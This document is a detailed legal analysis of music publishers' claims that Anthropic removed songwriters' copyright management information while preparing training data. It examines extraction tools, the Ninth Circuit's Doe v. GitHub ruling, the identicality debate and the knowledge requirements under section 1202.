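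The publishers also point to the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and his colleagues there used two tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, to build a training dataset called WebText. Several future Anthropic founders and employees, including Mann and Kaplan, used Newspaper to build its successor. This history suggests that they knew what Newspaper did, but it doesn't show which tool prepared the training text for Claude.

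### From the 2021 choice to current models

The publishers say that Anthropic continues to strip CMI in the same way "to this day", but the messages they quote about extraction tools date from 2021. Much of the training data for current models is newer. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, trained on public web information up to July 2025. Anthropic must have processed some of those pages four years after the discussion of jusText, and it could have changed tools several times by then.

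The Concord II plaintiffs acknowledge that when Anthropic collects text for a new Claude, it "may start with data already collected". If the company reused the saved output of its 2021 processing, later models could have been trained on pages without credits even after the engineers replaced the extraction tool. Anthropic's published descriptions of its training data don't settle the matter, because they don't name the extraction software.

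There is also no standard industry practice that a court could use to fill the gap. Many developers now use a newer tool called Trafilatura, which Hugging Face chose for its large FineWeb dataset in 2024. NVIDIA went back to jusText. In *Nemotron-CC*, Dan Su and colleagues (2025) found that jusText recovered more high-quality text from Common Crawl than Trafilatura did. AICC, another 2025 dataset, was built using a small language model to label the parts of each page instead of fixed rules.

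Researchers have also begun to combine extraction tools. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Jeffrey Li and colleagues found that the choice of tool substantially changes which pages pass later filtering, and that pooling the output of several tools yields more usable text. A developer who pools output might have two versions of the same lyrics page, one with the songwriter's name and one without.

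The publishers could be wrong about Newspaper and still be right that credits are missing, because a modern tool would probably still drop a copyright notice in a page's footer. But a conversation in 2021 doesn't show whether such a tool would also drop the title and the songwriter's name, which identify the song most clearly.

### The records that would settle it

Anthropic holds most of the records that could answer these questions, and the publishers would have to ask for them in discovery:

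- Raw and processed copies of the same page would show directly which credits went missing. For Common Crawl pages, the web address and crawl date should be enough to find the raw copy.
- The extraction code and its history of changes would show which tool Anthropic used at each date and with what settings. They would also show whether engineers saved the title and author fields from Newspaper and put them back into the text.
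- Processing logs would show which datasets went through that code, including whether Anthropic ever ran an extraction tool on The Pile.
- Records of training mixtures would connect a processed file to a particular Claude model. The publishers allege that Anthropic keeps a repository of every mixture its staff have used.
- The complete 2021 conversation, with the example page attached, would show whether the page had anything to do with songs and what the staff meant by "junk".

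Logs alone wouldn't be enough, because a record that Newspaper processed a million pages doesn't include what it extracted from each one. If Anthropic no longer has the raw pages from its own crawler, experts could run the old code on Common Crawl's copies of the same sites from around the same date. The publishers would then be relying on a reconstruction, but it would probably be persuasive if the page templates matched. Anthropic could look for evidence that the credits were kept by searching its processed text for known lyrics and checking whether the songwriters' names are still next to them.

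## Whether leaving credits out of a copy counts as removal

Even if the publishers prove that a songwriter's name was on a page Anthropic copied and is missing from the training corpus, Anthropic can still deny that it "removed" the name. It can argue that it made a new text file that never contained the name, and that leaving a credit out of a new copy is different from taking one off an old copy. On 16 September 2026, nineteen days after the publishers sued, the Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Doe v. GitHub*, for code written by an AI model. The court didn't decide whether the argument also works for text that a developer cleans before training, which is the main subject of Count IV.

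### The argument for requiring an identical copy

Before that ruling, several trial judges used a test called the identicality requirement. Under this test, as Sinatra (2024) describes it in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, the copy must be identical to the original except for the missing CMI, or the claim fails.

The argument behind the test goes like this:

1. Section 1202(b)(1) applies to people who remove or alter CMI. It doesn't impose a general duty to credit authors.
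2. To remove something is to take it away from a thing that had it.
3. The defendant must therefore have started with a copy that carried the credits, and taken them off.
4. Someone who writes a new text takes nothing off anything, however closely the text resembles an older one.
5. If a second text matches the original in everything except the credits, somebody probably removed them. If the content differs as well, somebody probably made a new work.

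The first four steps follow from the ordinary meaning of "remove" and are hard to fault. The fifth is a generalization about evidence, and it can lead a reader to miss a removal or to infer one that never happened. For example, a man might paste the lyrics of an invented song, "Harbour Road" by Ana Whitlock, from a licensed page, delete Whitlock's name and change "road" to "street". He has removed her name, although his version is not identical. A fan who types out the whole song perfectly from memory, without her name, has not removed anything.

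Judges also had a practical reason to want a narrow reading of "remove". With a minimum of $2,500 per violation, a broad reading could make it expensive to leave the author's name off a quotation or an imitation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, filed a brief on GitHub's side. In the group's *Doe v. Github* (2026), its head of intellectual property policy, John Lee, made the related argument that nobody has to put CMI on a new work merely because it resembles an older one.

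The double scienter requirement ought to protect most people who innocently leave out a credit. But Bersh (2026), in the Stanford Law Review note on generative AI, argued that courts have applied the intent requirement so loosely that it no longer limits the statute much. For that reason, Bersh wanted courts to adopt an identicality requirement for language models, which would confine liability to outputs that exactly match the training data.

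### The argument against it

The word "identical" doesn't appear in section 1202(b) or in the definition of CMI. Elsewhere in copyright law a copy doesn't have to be exact, so a singer who records "Harbour Road" with a few words changed has still copied the song.

The programmers who sued GitHub argued from the statute's text, context and purpose in their opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025). The Authors Guild and three trade associations for publishers supported them. The argument from purpose is probably the strongest. Congress wanted to stop people from removing ownership information in order to circulate copies without it. Under a strict identicality rule, a pirate could escape liability by deleting the songwriter's name and dropping the last verse, even though readers would be no more likely to learn who owned the song.

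The Third Circuit's *Murphy* decision, about the photograph of two radio hosts, is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "remove". The court let Peter Murphy's claim go forward even though his name stayed on the magazine page and was never in the station's scan. But the court was deciding whether a printed credit was CMI at all, so the decision only modestly supports a broad view of removal.

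These objections are strong against a demand for a perfect match but much weaker against the fourth step, because even a generous reading of the statute requires somebody to have removed something.

### How the Copilot case reached the Ninth Circuit

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest hosting service for open-source software. Copilot is a paid tool that suggests blocks of code in response to a programmer's prompts. GitHub and OpenAI built it on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on billions of lines of public code. According to *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024), two anonymous programmers filed the first complaint in November 2022. Others joined them later.

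The programmers had published their code under open-source licenses. Eleven of the thirteen licenses GitHub suggested to its users required anyone who copied or adapted the code to name its owner and include a copyright notice and the license terms. Such licenses generally don't restrict what people do with the code. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023) pointed out that this made it hard to call training an infringement. The programmers therefore built their case on the missing attribution. Music publishers don't have this difficulty because they never offered their lyrics to the public on open terms, and they are suing over the copying as well.

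Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal trial court where the publishers have sued, ruled on the CMI claims three times. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, he dismissed several claims in May 2023, including two under other parts of section 1202, but let the removal and distribution claims continue. He also held that the programmers lacked standing to seek money, so they added examples of Copilot producing code that three of them had written.

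The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.* (2024) quotes a damaging allegation from the programmers' amended complaint, that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification". By modifications they meant near-identical copies with trivial changes, or code that recreated the same algorithm. Judge Tigar applied the identicality requirement and dismissed the claims in January 2024, with leave to amend.

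The programmers tried again, this time citing research on memorization. Judge Tigar was not persuaded, because the research suggested that Copilot rarely repeated its training code unless a user first gave it a long passage of very similar code. On 24 June 2024 he dismissed the CMI claim with prejudice.

Two months later, Judge William Orrick of the same court dismissed the CMI claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI* with prejudice. Visual artists had sued the companies behind several image generators, and Judge Orrick followed Judge Tigar's approach because the generated images weren't identical to the artists' work. Anthropic cites *Andersen* against the music publishers.

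Other judges had refused to require an identical copy. On 27 September 2024, Judge Tigar sent a legal question to the appeals court through an interlocutory appeal, which lets a trial judge refer an important and disputed question before the case ends, when a losing party can usually appeal. The question, as set out in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, was whether sections 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) impose an identicality requirement.

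On appeal, the defense no longer relied on the identicality requirement, which it called a straw man. It argued instead that a defendant must actually remove or alter CMI on an existing work. A three-judge panel heard the case in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the judges questioned how to draw the legal lines, and *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) describes the panel as skeptical of the programmers.

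### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller, with no dissent. On the programmers' own allegations, Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained CMI, rather than removing it from copies of existing protected works. In a passage that CCIA quotes, the court wrote that a plaintiff must allege that the defendant "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Pointing to a similar or derivative work that lacks the CMI isn't enough without facts showing removal or alteration.

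The Ninth Circuit's reasoning differs from Judge Tigar's identicality requirement in a way that matters for lyrics. The programmers had alleged that Copilot sometimes produced "identical copies" of its training code, and they gave examples of their own code that they called "essentially verbatim". An exact match could have met Judge Tigar's requirement, but it fails under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning if the model generated the text and nobody removed credits from an existing copy.

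The Ninth Circuit's rule is also more favorable to plaintiffs in one respect, because its wording doesn't require the two texts to match. A defendant who deletes a songwriter's name from a lyrics file and then changes a verse would still seem to have removed CMI from a copy of an existing work. According to CCIA, the court recognized that its decision doesn't automatically protect works that are substantially similar to others, and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. So the panel could decide the appeal without adopting the identicality requirement. Plaintiffs now have to prove removal, and they can use a close match as evidence.

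For word-for-word outputs, the ruling gives AI developers more protection than Bersh had proposed a few months earlier. Bersh would have kept developers liable for outputs that exactly match training data, arguing that the removal is clear in those cases and that developers can avoid it.

The programmers also tried to argue that the companies had stripped CMI while preparing code for training. The panel called this the "input" theory and held that the programmers had forfeited it because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they hadn't given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The court therefore didn't decide whether a developer violates section 1202 by deleting credits before training.

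Some reactions made the ruling sound broader than it was. CCIA announced in its headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI training", though it acknowledged in the article that the decision is not a blanket defense. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also filed a brief, described the ruling more accurately in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026). He praised the court for refusing to expand a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

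The ruling already binds Judge Lee in all the music cases, because a published Ninth Circuit opinion binds trial judges in the circuit from the day the court files it, even if the losing side asks for a rehearing.

### Whether an extraction tool removes anything

The publishers' best response to *GitHub* is that Count IV mostly rests on a theory that the programmers in that case forfeited. They allege that Anthropic obtained a page with the songwriter's name on it, ran software on the page, and saved the lyrics without the name. This fits the Ninth Circuit's wording fairly well, because the song is an existing protected work, the scraped page contains a copy of it, and the software discards part of what was on that copy.

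An editor who opens a document, deletes the author's name and saves the result under a new filename has removed the name, even though the old file still exists. Anthropic could argue that the cleaned file is a new copy that never had the name in it, and that the scraped page may still be on its servers with every credit in place, but this is too literal to be convincing. An extraction tool also works differently from a model generating code. The tool copies the parts of the original page that its rules select, while the model predicts text from patterns it learned earlier.

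If a court read "remove" very literally, the choice of tool might matter. Newspaper deletes footers and bylines from a working copy of the page in the computer's memory before it picks out the article. The Ninth Circuit has treated a program loaded into memory as a copy since *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* in 1993, so the publishers could argue that Newspaper literally removes credits from a copy. jusText labels each block of text and writes out the ones it selects, which looks more like selective copying. It would be strange for liability to depend on this difference, since either program can produce the same file.

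Before *GitHub*, trial judges had let similar claims past the dismissal stage, in rulings that do not bind Judge Lee. In *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York let a news site pursue its claim that OpenAI had used Dragnet and Newspaper to strip credits from articles. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco did the same in March 2025 for authors who accused Meta of stripping copyright information from pirated books, although Meta later defeated that claim on fair use grounds.

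Claims about training data can also fail early. In the weeks before the *GitHub* decision, a California federal judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action accusing Meta of removing CMI from art used in training, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The judge let the artist amend the complaint, so the dismissal probably didn't rule out the theory altogether.

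### Anthropic's argument about complete songs

Anthropic made a more ambitious argument in Concord II, six weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026), Anthropic argued that section 1202 applies only when CMI is removed from a complete copyrighted work, which for the publishers would mean a musical composition with both music and words. Anthropic said the publishers never allege that it had complete compositions.

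If Judge Lee accepted this argument, a page of lyrics could never support a CMI claim based on the copyright in the whole composition. Anthropic could delete the songwriter's name from every page on Musixmatch, and such a claim would fail because the pages lack the melody. The argument has some basis in earlier rulings, in which a few trial judges used the identicality requirement to dismiss claims over partial copies. But it produces odd results outside music. Someone could remove the last page of a 300-page novel, delete the author's name from the rest, and argue that no complete work had lost its CMI.

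It also isn't obvious that a page of lyrics is incomplete in any way that should matter. Copyright in a musical composition covers the accompanying words, and a lyricist has a copyright in words that no one has set to music yet. The statute's definition of CMI doesn't require a copy to contain the whole work.

*GitHub* is of only limited help to Anthropic here. Anthropic's lawyers can emphasize that the Ninth Circuit referred to copies of existing "works", but the court was distinguishing existing copies from newly created text, not deciding whether an existing copy had to be complete.

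The facts alleged in the music cases could also hurt Anthropic's position. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes Concord II as a suit over sheet music and songbooks, which ordinarily print the melody with the words. According to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also accuse Anthropic of taking both sheet music and lyrics, and of destroying physical copies as it scanned them. If those allegations are true, Anthropic had complete compositions. The publishers would still have to show that it removed credits from them, and most of their evidence about removal concerns web pages.

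The Concord II publishers opposed the motion on 31 August. They told Judge Lee that Anthropic had mischaracterized the law and ignored their extensive allegations in its "thin challenges".

She had set the hearing for 4 November, and Law360 reported that she dismissed claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei that day, with leave to amend. Law360's summary doesn't identify the claims, but she probably didn't dismiss the whole case, because Anthropic had challenged only the CMI claim and the part of the infringement claim about Claude's outputs. She presumably dismissed at least one of those, but it is unclear whether she dismissed the CMI claim.

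If Judge Lee did dismiss the CMI claim, the effect on Sony and Warner Chappell depends heavily on the reason. A ruling that section 1202 protects only complete compositions would undermine most of Count IV, since most of the alleged removal concerns lyrics alone. A ruling that the Concord II publishers hadn't described the removal in enough detail would be much less serious, and Sony and Warner Chappell could respond by adding facts about particular pages. Leave to amend fits the second ruling better, though the Concord II publishers could also answer the first by saying more about sheet music. A third amended complaint in Concord II would show what those publishers thought they had to fix.

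### How Anthropic has used the GitHub ruling

Anthropic's October motion against BMG suggests how it will attack Count IV. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic made two arguments against the CMI claim. For Claude's outputs, it relied on *GitHub*, because the Ninth Circuit had treated a language model's outputs as new works. For training, it argued that BMG hadn't plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed CMI from BMG's compositions or had the required mental states.

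The second argument is mainly about missing facts, and Anthropic needs it because *GitHub* left the input theory undecided. BMG's allegations that Anthropic removed CMI from "torrented works" and used datasets prepared by others have the same weaknesses as their counterparts in the Sony and Warner Chappell complaint. The internal message about "useless junk" helps BMG more, because it gives Judge Lee some reason to infer that Anthropic's own software removed notices.

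In Concord I, Anthropic is asking for summary judgment on the CMI claim. It offered to file a short extra brief on *GitHub*, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The hearing on both sides' motions was scheduled for 21 October. A decision in Concord I could be more informative than one in BMG's case, because Judge Lee would have evidence about what the software did to the lyrics.

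### One song in three places

The three approaches lead to different results depending on where the words of "Harbour Road" appear. In each case below, the original has a notice naming Example Songs as the owner, and the new copy does not.

| Copy without the notice | Identicality requirement | Ninth Circuit's rule | Anthropic's complete-work rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the lyrics, saved from a web page | Probably satisfied | Probably satisfied | Not satisfied, because the page had no melody |
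| The words alone, taken from a songbook page | Doubtful, because the melody is missing too | Probably satisfied | Arguably satisfied, because the page had the whole song |
| Four lines in a reply from Claude | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The publishers' case is strongest for the saved web page. A court applying the identicality requirement sensibly would compare only the lyrics, since any extraction tool also discards menus and advertisements. But a tool might also drop a chorus of "na na na", and the lyrics would then no longer match. Under a strict test, a developer could escape liability because its software worked poorly. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the lost chorus shouldn't matter as long as Anthropic started with a page that had the notice.

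With a songbook, the answer depends on what Anthropic did after acquiring it. If software extracted the words but not the notice, the publishers could argue that Anthropic removed CMI from a copy of the complete song. Anthropic would probably respond that it only selected some text from the page. If the publishers are right that Anthropic destroyed the books it scanned, it couldn't add that the printed originals still exist with their credits. However, a scan of the full page would normally include the notice, so any removal would have come later, perhaps when software turned the image into text.

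A removal claim based on the four lines from Claude fails under every approach, and one based on a complete, word-perfect lyric would probably fail under *GitHub* as well. The publishers could still use such an output as weak evidence about the training corpus. It would be weak because a model trained on fully credited pages may leave out the songwriter's name simply because the user asked for the words. If Claude added "Written by Ana Whitlock" without being asked, that would help Anthropic a little by suggesting that some of the training text kept her name next to the song.

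The answer could change if Claude searched the web for "Harbour Road", opened a licensed lyrics page and repeated the words without the notice. Claude would be working from an existing copy with its credits attached, which is closer to what an extraction tool does than to what Copilot did. Anthropic couldn't rely as easily on *GitHub*, which was about code that a model generated from its training.

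## What Anthropic must have known

Even if the publishers prove that Anthropic's software removed songwriters' names from lyrics pages, they must still meet the double scienter requirement, which concerns what Anthropic's people intended and knew. The public evidence on this is mostly a few messages staff exchanged in 2021 about cleaning web pages. In Concord I, Judge Lee decided that allegations based on those messages were enough for a CMI claim to proceed. The messages may not be enough to prove such a claim, because engineers who only wanted better training text could have written the same things.

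### Intent to remove, and knowledge about infringement

The first half of double scienter depends on which paragraph of section 1202(b) the publishers sue under. Section 1202(b)(1) requires intentional removal, while under section 1202(b)(3) a distributor only has to know that someone removed the CMI without authority. The second half, which concerns infringement, is the same for both.

"Reasonable grounds to know" is an objective test based on what a sensible person with the defendant's information would have concluded, so a defendant who never thought about infringement can still be liable. The test applies only in civil suits, and a prosecutor would have to prove actual knowledge.

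Suppose a choir director has permission from Example Songs to print the words of "Harbour Road" in a concert program, and she deletes Ana Whitlock's name and the copyright notice so that the words fit on one page in large type. She removes CMI on purpose, but she doesn't violate the statute as long as she has no reason to expect anybody to copy the page unlawfully.

Now suppose she knows that the choir's treasurer makes unlicensed songbooks out of old programs, using only pages without an owner's name. The same deletion would probably violate the statute, even though she still made it for the large type.

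### The photographs that lost their metadata

The leading case on knowledge in the Ninth Circuit is *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), which binds Judge Lee. Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for real estate agents. The agents uploaded the pictures to home-listing databases, many of which ran on CoreLogic's software. A digital photograph can carry metadata, information stored in the file but not visible in the picture, such as the photographer's name and a copyright notice. CoreLogic's software made smaller versions of the pictures, and the metadata didn't carry over.

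The photographers argued that CoreLogic should have known that removing metadata would help infringers, because people could then use a picture without getting caught. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument and upheld summary judgment for CoreLogic. Any removal of CMI makes infringement a little easier to get away with, so if that general possibility were enough, the statute's knowledge requirement would have no effect. The court required an affirmative showing, which could rest on a past pattern of conduct, that the defendant knew or had reasonable grounds to know the "probable future impact" of its actions. The photographers didn't have to prove that a specific infringement had already happened.

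The photographers had no evidence that they used metadata to find or prevent infringement, and the court noted that someone determined to use a photograph undetected could delete the metadata himself.

Like an extraction tool, CoreLogic's software loses credits while doing something useful. But the photographers who sued CoreLogic were predicting that strangers might infringe the copyright in their pictures. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say Anthropic itself was infringing when it ran the tool, so they don't need to predict anyone else's behavior.

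The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained this difference in *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020). A BuzzFeed reporter had used Gregory Mango's photograph without permission and credited it to a law firm. BuzzFeed argued that the reporter had no reason to think the false credit would lead anyone else to infringe. The court held that it was enough for him to know the credit would conceal BuzzFeed's own infringement. The decision doesn't bind Judge Lee, but she relied on it in Concord I.

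*Stevens* still matters when the infringement is the defendant's own. A missing credit could help hide almost any copying, and it would be odd for courts to require a probable effect on other people's infringement but accept a remote possibility of concealing the defendant's. The publishers will probably have to explain how removing the credits would conceal infringement.

### Two claims with too few facts

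*Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) was an early test of these rules against a language model's developer. The novelist Paul Tremblay, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors alleged that OpenAI had removed CMI from their books during training. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the same court as Judge Lee, dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs gave no facts to support it. The ChatGPT book summaries they gave as examples didn't support it either, since the summaries mentioned the authors' names.

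The authors also pointed out that OpenAI wouldn't disclose which books it had used. They argued that OpenAI knowingly enabled infringement by keeping this secret, because ChatGPT's users couldn't tell whether a reply copied a book. The judge found no legal support for the idea that keeping a dataset secret showed what OpenAI knew about the effect of deleting CMI from it.

The first CMI claim in Concord I had similar problems. Anthropic's motion to dismiss (2024) challenged the claim about training separately from the claim about Claude's outputs, and Judge Lee dismissed both on 26 March 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the section 1202(b)(3) claim failed because the plaintiffs hadn't given specific facts to show that Anthropic knew its training process would aid or conceal infringement. The law firm Loeb & Loeb pointed to another weakness, the plaintiffs' own statement that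 Claude sometimes credited the lyrics it produced.

### How Judge Lee inferred knowledge

The amended complaint included the messages about Newspaper and jusText. On 6 October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim go ahead, in an order in which Judge Lee drew an inference from several allegations that she had to assume were true:

1. Some of Anthropic's co-founders knew that language models memorize "A LOT" of their training data and "regurgitate" it.
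2. Anthropic therefore knew that when Claude reproduced lyrics, it would reproduce their CMI too, unless Anthropic took the CMI out of the training data.
3. The co-founders chose Newspaper over jusText because Newspaper was better at removing CMI.
4. So Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know that removing CMI from the training data would conceal its own infringement.

For the allegation about memorization, Judge Lee's order cites *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Mann, Kaplan, Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote it. The paper is good evidence that they knew large models could memorize a great deal. But it discussed memorization mainly as a problem for testing, since a model that has already seen a test's questions may score better than it should, and a person could understand that problem without thinking about songwriters'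 credits.

The third allegation depends on how the plaintiffs interpret the messages. Staff allegedly preferred Newspaper after seeing it remove a notice that jusText had left in. That doesn't establish that they preferred it because the removed text was CMI, though Judge Lee had to read the allegations in the plaintiffs' favor.

Anthropic objected that the allegations showed at most that it wanted to remove CMI, not why. It asked Judge Lee to follow *Tremblay*. She replied that the *Tremblay* allegations were conclusory, and that the judge there was considering whether OpenAI had enabled infringement by ChatGPT's users, whereas the music publishers accused Anthropic of hiding its own infringement. She found *Kadrey v. Meta* more helpful, where the plaintiffs had alleged that Meta knew its model would produce CMI unless the company removed it from the training data.

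In that motion, Anthropic didn't dispute that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged intentional removal of CMI, or distribution of lyrics with knowledge that the CMI was gone. It also didn't dispute that they had adequately alleged that Claude's outputs left the CMI out. These choices applied only to the motion. They were probably tactical, because the plaintiffs alleged that senior Anthropic staff had compared two tools and praised the one that removed a notice, which made intent hard to contest.

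The section 1202(b)(3) claim was easier to decide. Judge Lee treated Anthropic's distribution of lyrics without CMI as undisputed for the moment, which left only the question of what it knew about infringement. She applied the same inference as before. She again distinguished *Tremblay*, because the plaintiffs in that case hadn't alleged that OpenAI distributed copies of their books. The music publishers had alleged that Anthropic wanted Claude to reproduce the expressive content of their lyrics without the CMI.

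Anthropic would probably contest distribution now, because the court in *GitHub* has since treated a model's outputs as new works. Judge Lee's reasoning about the training data under section 1202(b)(1) isn't open to that objection. Sony and Warner Chappell quote the same messages before the same judge, so their allegations about knowledge will probably survive a motion to dismiss.

### What each side argued after discovery

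In its April 2026 motion for summary judgment, Anthropic argued that the plaintiffs had not shown double scienter, the two mental states the claim requires. It also said that, after almost two years of discovery, they "have not identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026).

These arguments about missing evidence can be enough. Because the plaintiffs have the burden of proof at trial, Anthropic can ask for judgment by pointing to what is missing, and the plaintiffs must then supply it with documents or testimony. Judge Lee's inference now has to rest on the messages, what Mann and Kaplan said under oath, and whatever else discovery produced.

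According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the publishers have not shown that any CMI was removed. PayAuthors also reports that Anthropic says it collected the lyrics along with other web text, and that its September reply called them a tiny fraction of that text. If that is right, the people who chose an extraction tool may not have been thinking about songs.

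The plaintiffs probably left the CMI claim out of their own motion because disputes about someone's state of mind are hard to win without a trial. They defended the claim in their combined opposition and reply, filed on 17 August. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarizes the brief's arguments on fair use and Claude's outputs but does not cover the evidence about extraction tools.

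Some of the plaintiffs' allegations about outputs should also help them show knowledge. They argue that Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could reproduce them. If so, Anthropic did not merely collect the lyrics by accident while crawling the web. According to PayAuthors, the plaintiffs also quote Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal. The remark suggests that he saw a legal problem with copyrighted outputs, but it gives little indication of whether he saw one with training and does not mention credits.

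The two sides disagree about when Anthropic added guardrails, the measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. The plaintiffs say Anthropic added them only after they sued, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them. If Anthropic is right, it has a decent answer to the charge that it wanted Claude to produce lyrics with the names missing, because it was trying to stop Claude from producing the lyrics at all. But the guardrails would also show that Anthropic expected Claude to reproduce lyrics sometimes, which would support the memorization step in Judge Lee's inference.

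The night before Anthropic filed its April brief, the plaintiffs dropped their claims that it was responsible for infringement by Claude's users, but they kept the CMI claim. In 2025 they had also argued that the missing credits would conceal infringement by users, and Judge Lee hadn't needed to decide whether that was enough to support the claim. They may still be able to make that argument, because section 1202 covers concealing anyone's infringement and doesn't require a separate claim over that infringement.

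Anthropic's own defense could help the publishers. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude for lyrics directly infringes. If Judge Lee agrees, the publishers could argue that Anthropic knew about infringement by users and made it easier or helped conceal it. They would then have to meet *Stevens* in full, with evidence that Anthropic had reason to expect that removing the credits would probably have this effect. In October 2025, Judge Lee found it plausible, based on allegations about the guardrails, that Anthropic actually knew of specific infringements by users. Anthropic said those allegations were untrue.

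Judge Lee heard the summary judgment motions on 21 October. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as unsure how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. Separating training from outputs would make sense for the CMI claims as well, since Anthropic may have known different things about each.

### Would engineers have written the same messages anyway?

Anthropic's staff had an ordinary reason to want copyright notices out of the training text. A model learns very little from a footer repeated on thousands of pages, and if it learns the footer too well, it may start adding "© 2019" to its answers. Staff who thought this way would naturally call leftover page text "useless junk" and prefer the tool that left less of it. They would also want the footnotes on the example page removed, which a plan to hide copying doesn't explain.

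The quoted messages about extraction tools give little reason to think the engineers wanted to hide infringement rather than clean text. Engineers who wanted clean text would very probably have compared tools and praised the cleaner result. Engineers who wanted to hide infringement might have done the same, but they might also have mentioned owners, lawsuits or getting caught at some point, and none of these messages does. Cleaning was also the likelier motive before considering the messages, because other developers used the same tools to prepare web text.

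Evidence that Anthropic targeted ownership information in particular would better show a wish to conceal. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, for example, alleged that a Meta engineer wrote a script to strip the word "copyright" from pirated e-books. Newspaper, by contrast, is a general tool that anyone can download. A message in which Anthropic's staff insisted on removing the notices but kept other clutter would be much more damaging than any now public.

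### Does the reason for the removal matter?

The publishers don't have to prove that Anthropic wanted to conceal anything, because liability under the statute depends on what Anthropic knew would follow from removing the CMI, not on why it did so. The *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* in *Kadrey*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, likewise describes section 1202(b)(1) as covering a person who "knows or has reason to" know of the connection with infringement. When Anthropic objected in 2025 that the publishers hadn't alleged why it removed the CMI, it was asking for more than the statute requires.

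Motive is still relevant as evidence of knowledge. Someone who deletes credits to hide copying must believe the deletion will help hide it, so proof of that motive would nearly prove knowledge. If the motive was only to improve the text, the publishers have to prove knowledge some other way.

The purpose of the cleaning may also affect whether Anthropic removed CMI "intentionally". In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), a federal trial court in California rejected a photographer's CMI claim against an image search engine whose crawler copied his pictures without the text around them. It did so partly because nothing showed that the loss of the text was more than an unintended side effect of how the crawler worked. Anthropic could make the same argument about Newspaper. Its position would be weaker than the search engine's if the publishers prove that staff saw the tool remove a notice and adopted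 it partly for that reason. The publishers would find it harder to prove intentional removal of songwriters' names and song titles, which don't appear in the messages.

A defendant can have an innocent reason for removing a credit and still know that the removal will help hide infringement. Suppose a website owner copies "Harbour Road" from a licensed page without permission and deletes "Lyrics © Example Songs" because the line spoils his layout. He also knows that visitors will no longer see who owns the song and are less likely to wonder whether he had permission to post it. A jury could find that he had reasonable grounds to know the deletion would conceal his infringement. A jury could reach the same conclusion about Anthropic even if it believed everything the company's engineers said about clean data, but only if removing the credits was likely to hide Anthropic's copying from somebody.

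### From whom was anything concealed?

Nobody outside Anthropic could see its training corpus, whereas the website owner's page was open to visitors. When the company deleted a songwriter's name from a file in that corpus, it didn't mislead the publishers about the file's contents, because they had never seen them. *Mango* differs because BuzzFeed published the photograph with the wrong credit.

Missing credits also wouldn't hide much from someone with access to the corpus. An expert looking for "Hallelujah" would search for its lyrics, which are still there. The missing notices might make it slower to list every song belonging to a particular owner, but the publishers could still check for the songs on their own list.

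So the concealment has to happen through Claude's outputs, as Judge Lee's reliance on memorization implies. A user who asks for the lyrics to "Hallelujah" already knows the song's title, and probably knows or can easily find out who wrote it. If Claude leaves out Leonard Cohen's name, the user is hardly deceived about where the words came from.

The publishers have a stronger argument about users who don't ask for an existing song. The Concord I plaintiffs said in their 2023 complaint that when they asked Claude to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it produced lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". A user who didn't know the song might think those lyrics were new. McLean's name and a copyright notice would have revealed the copying, so their absence conceals it from that user.

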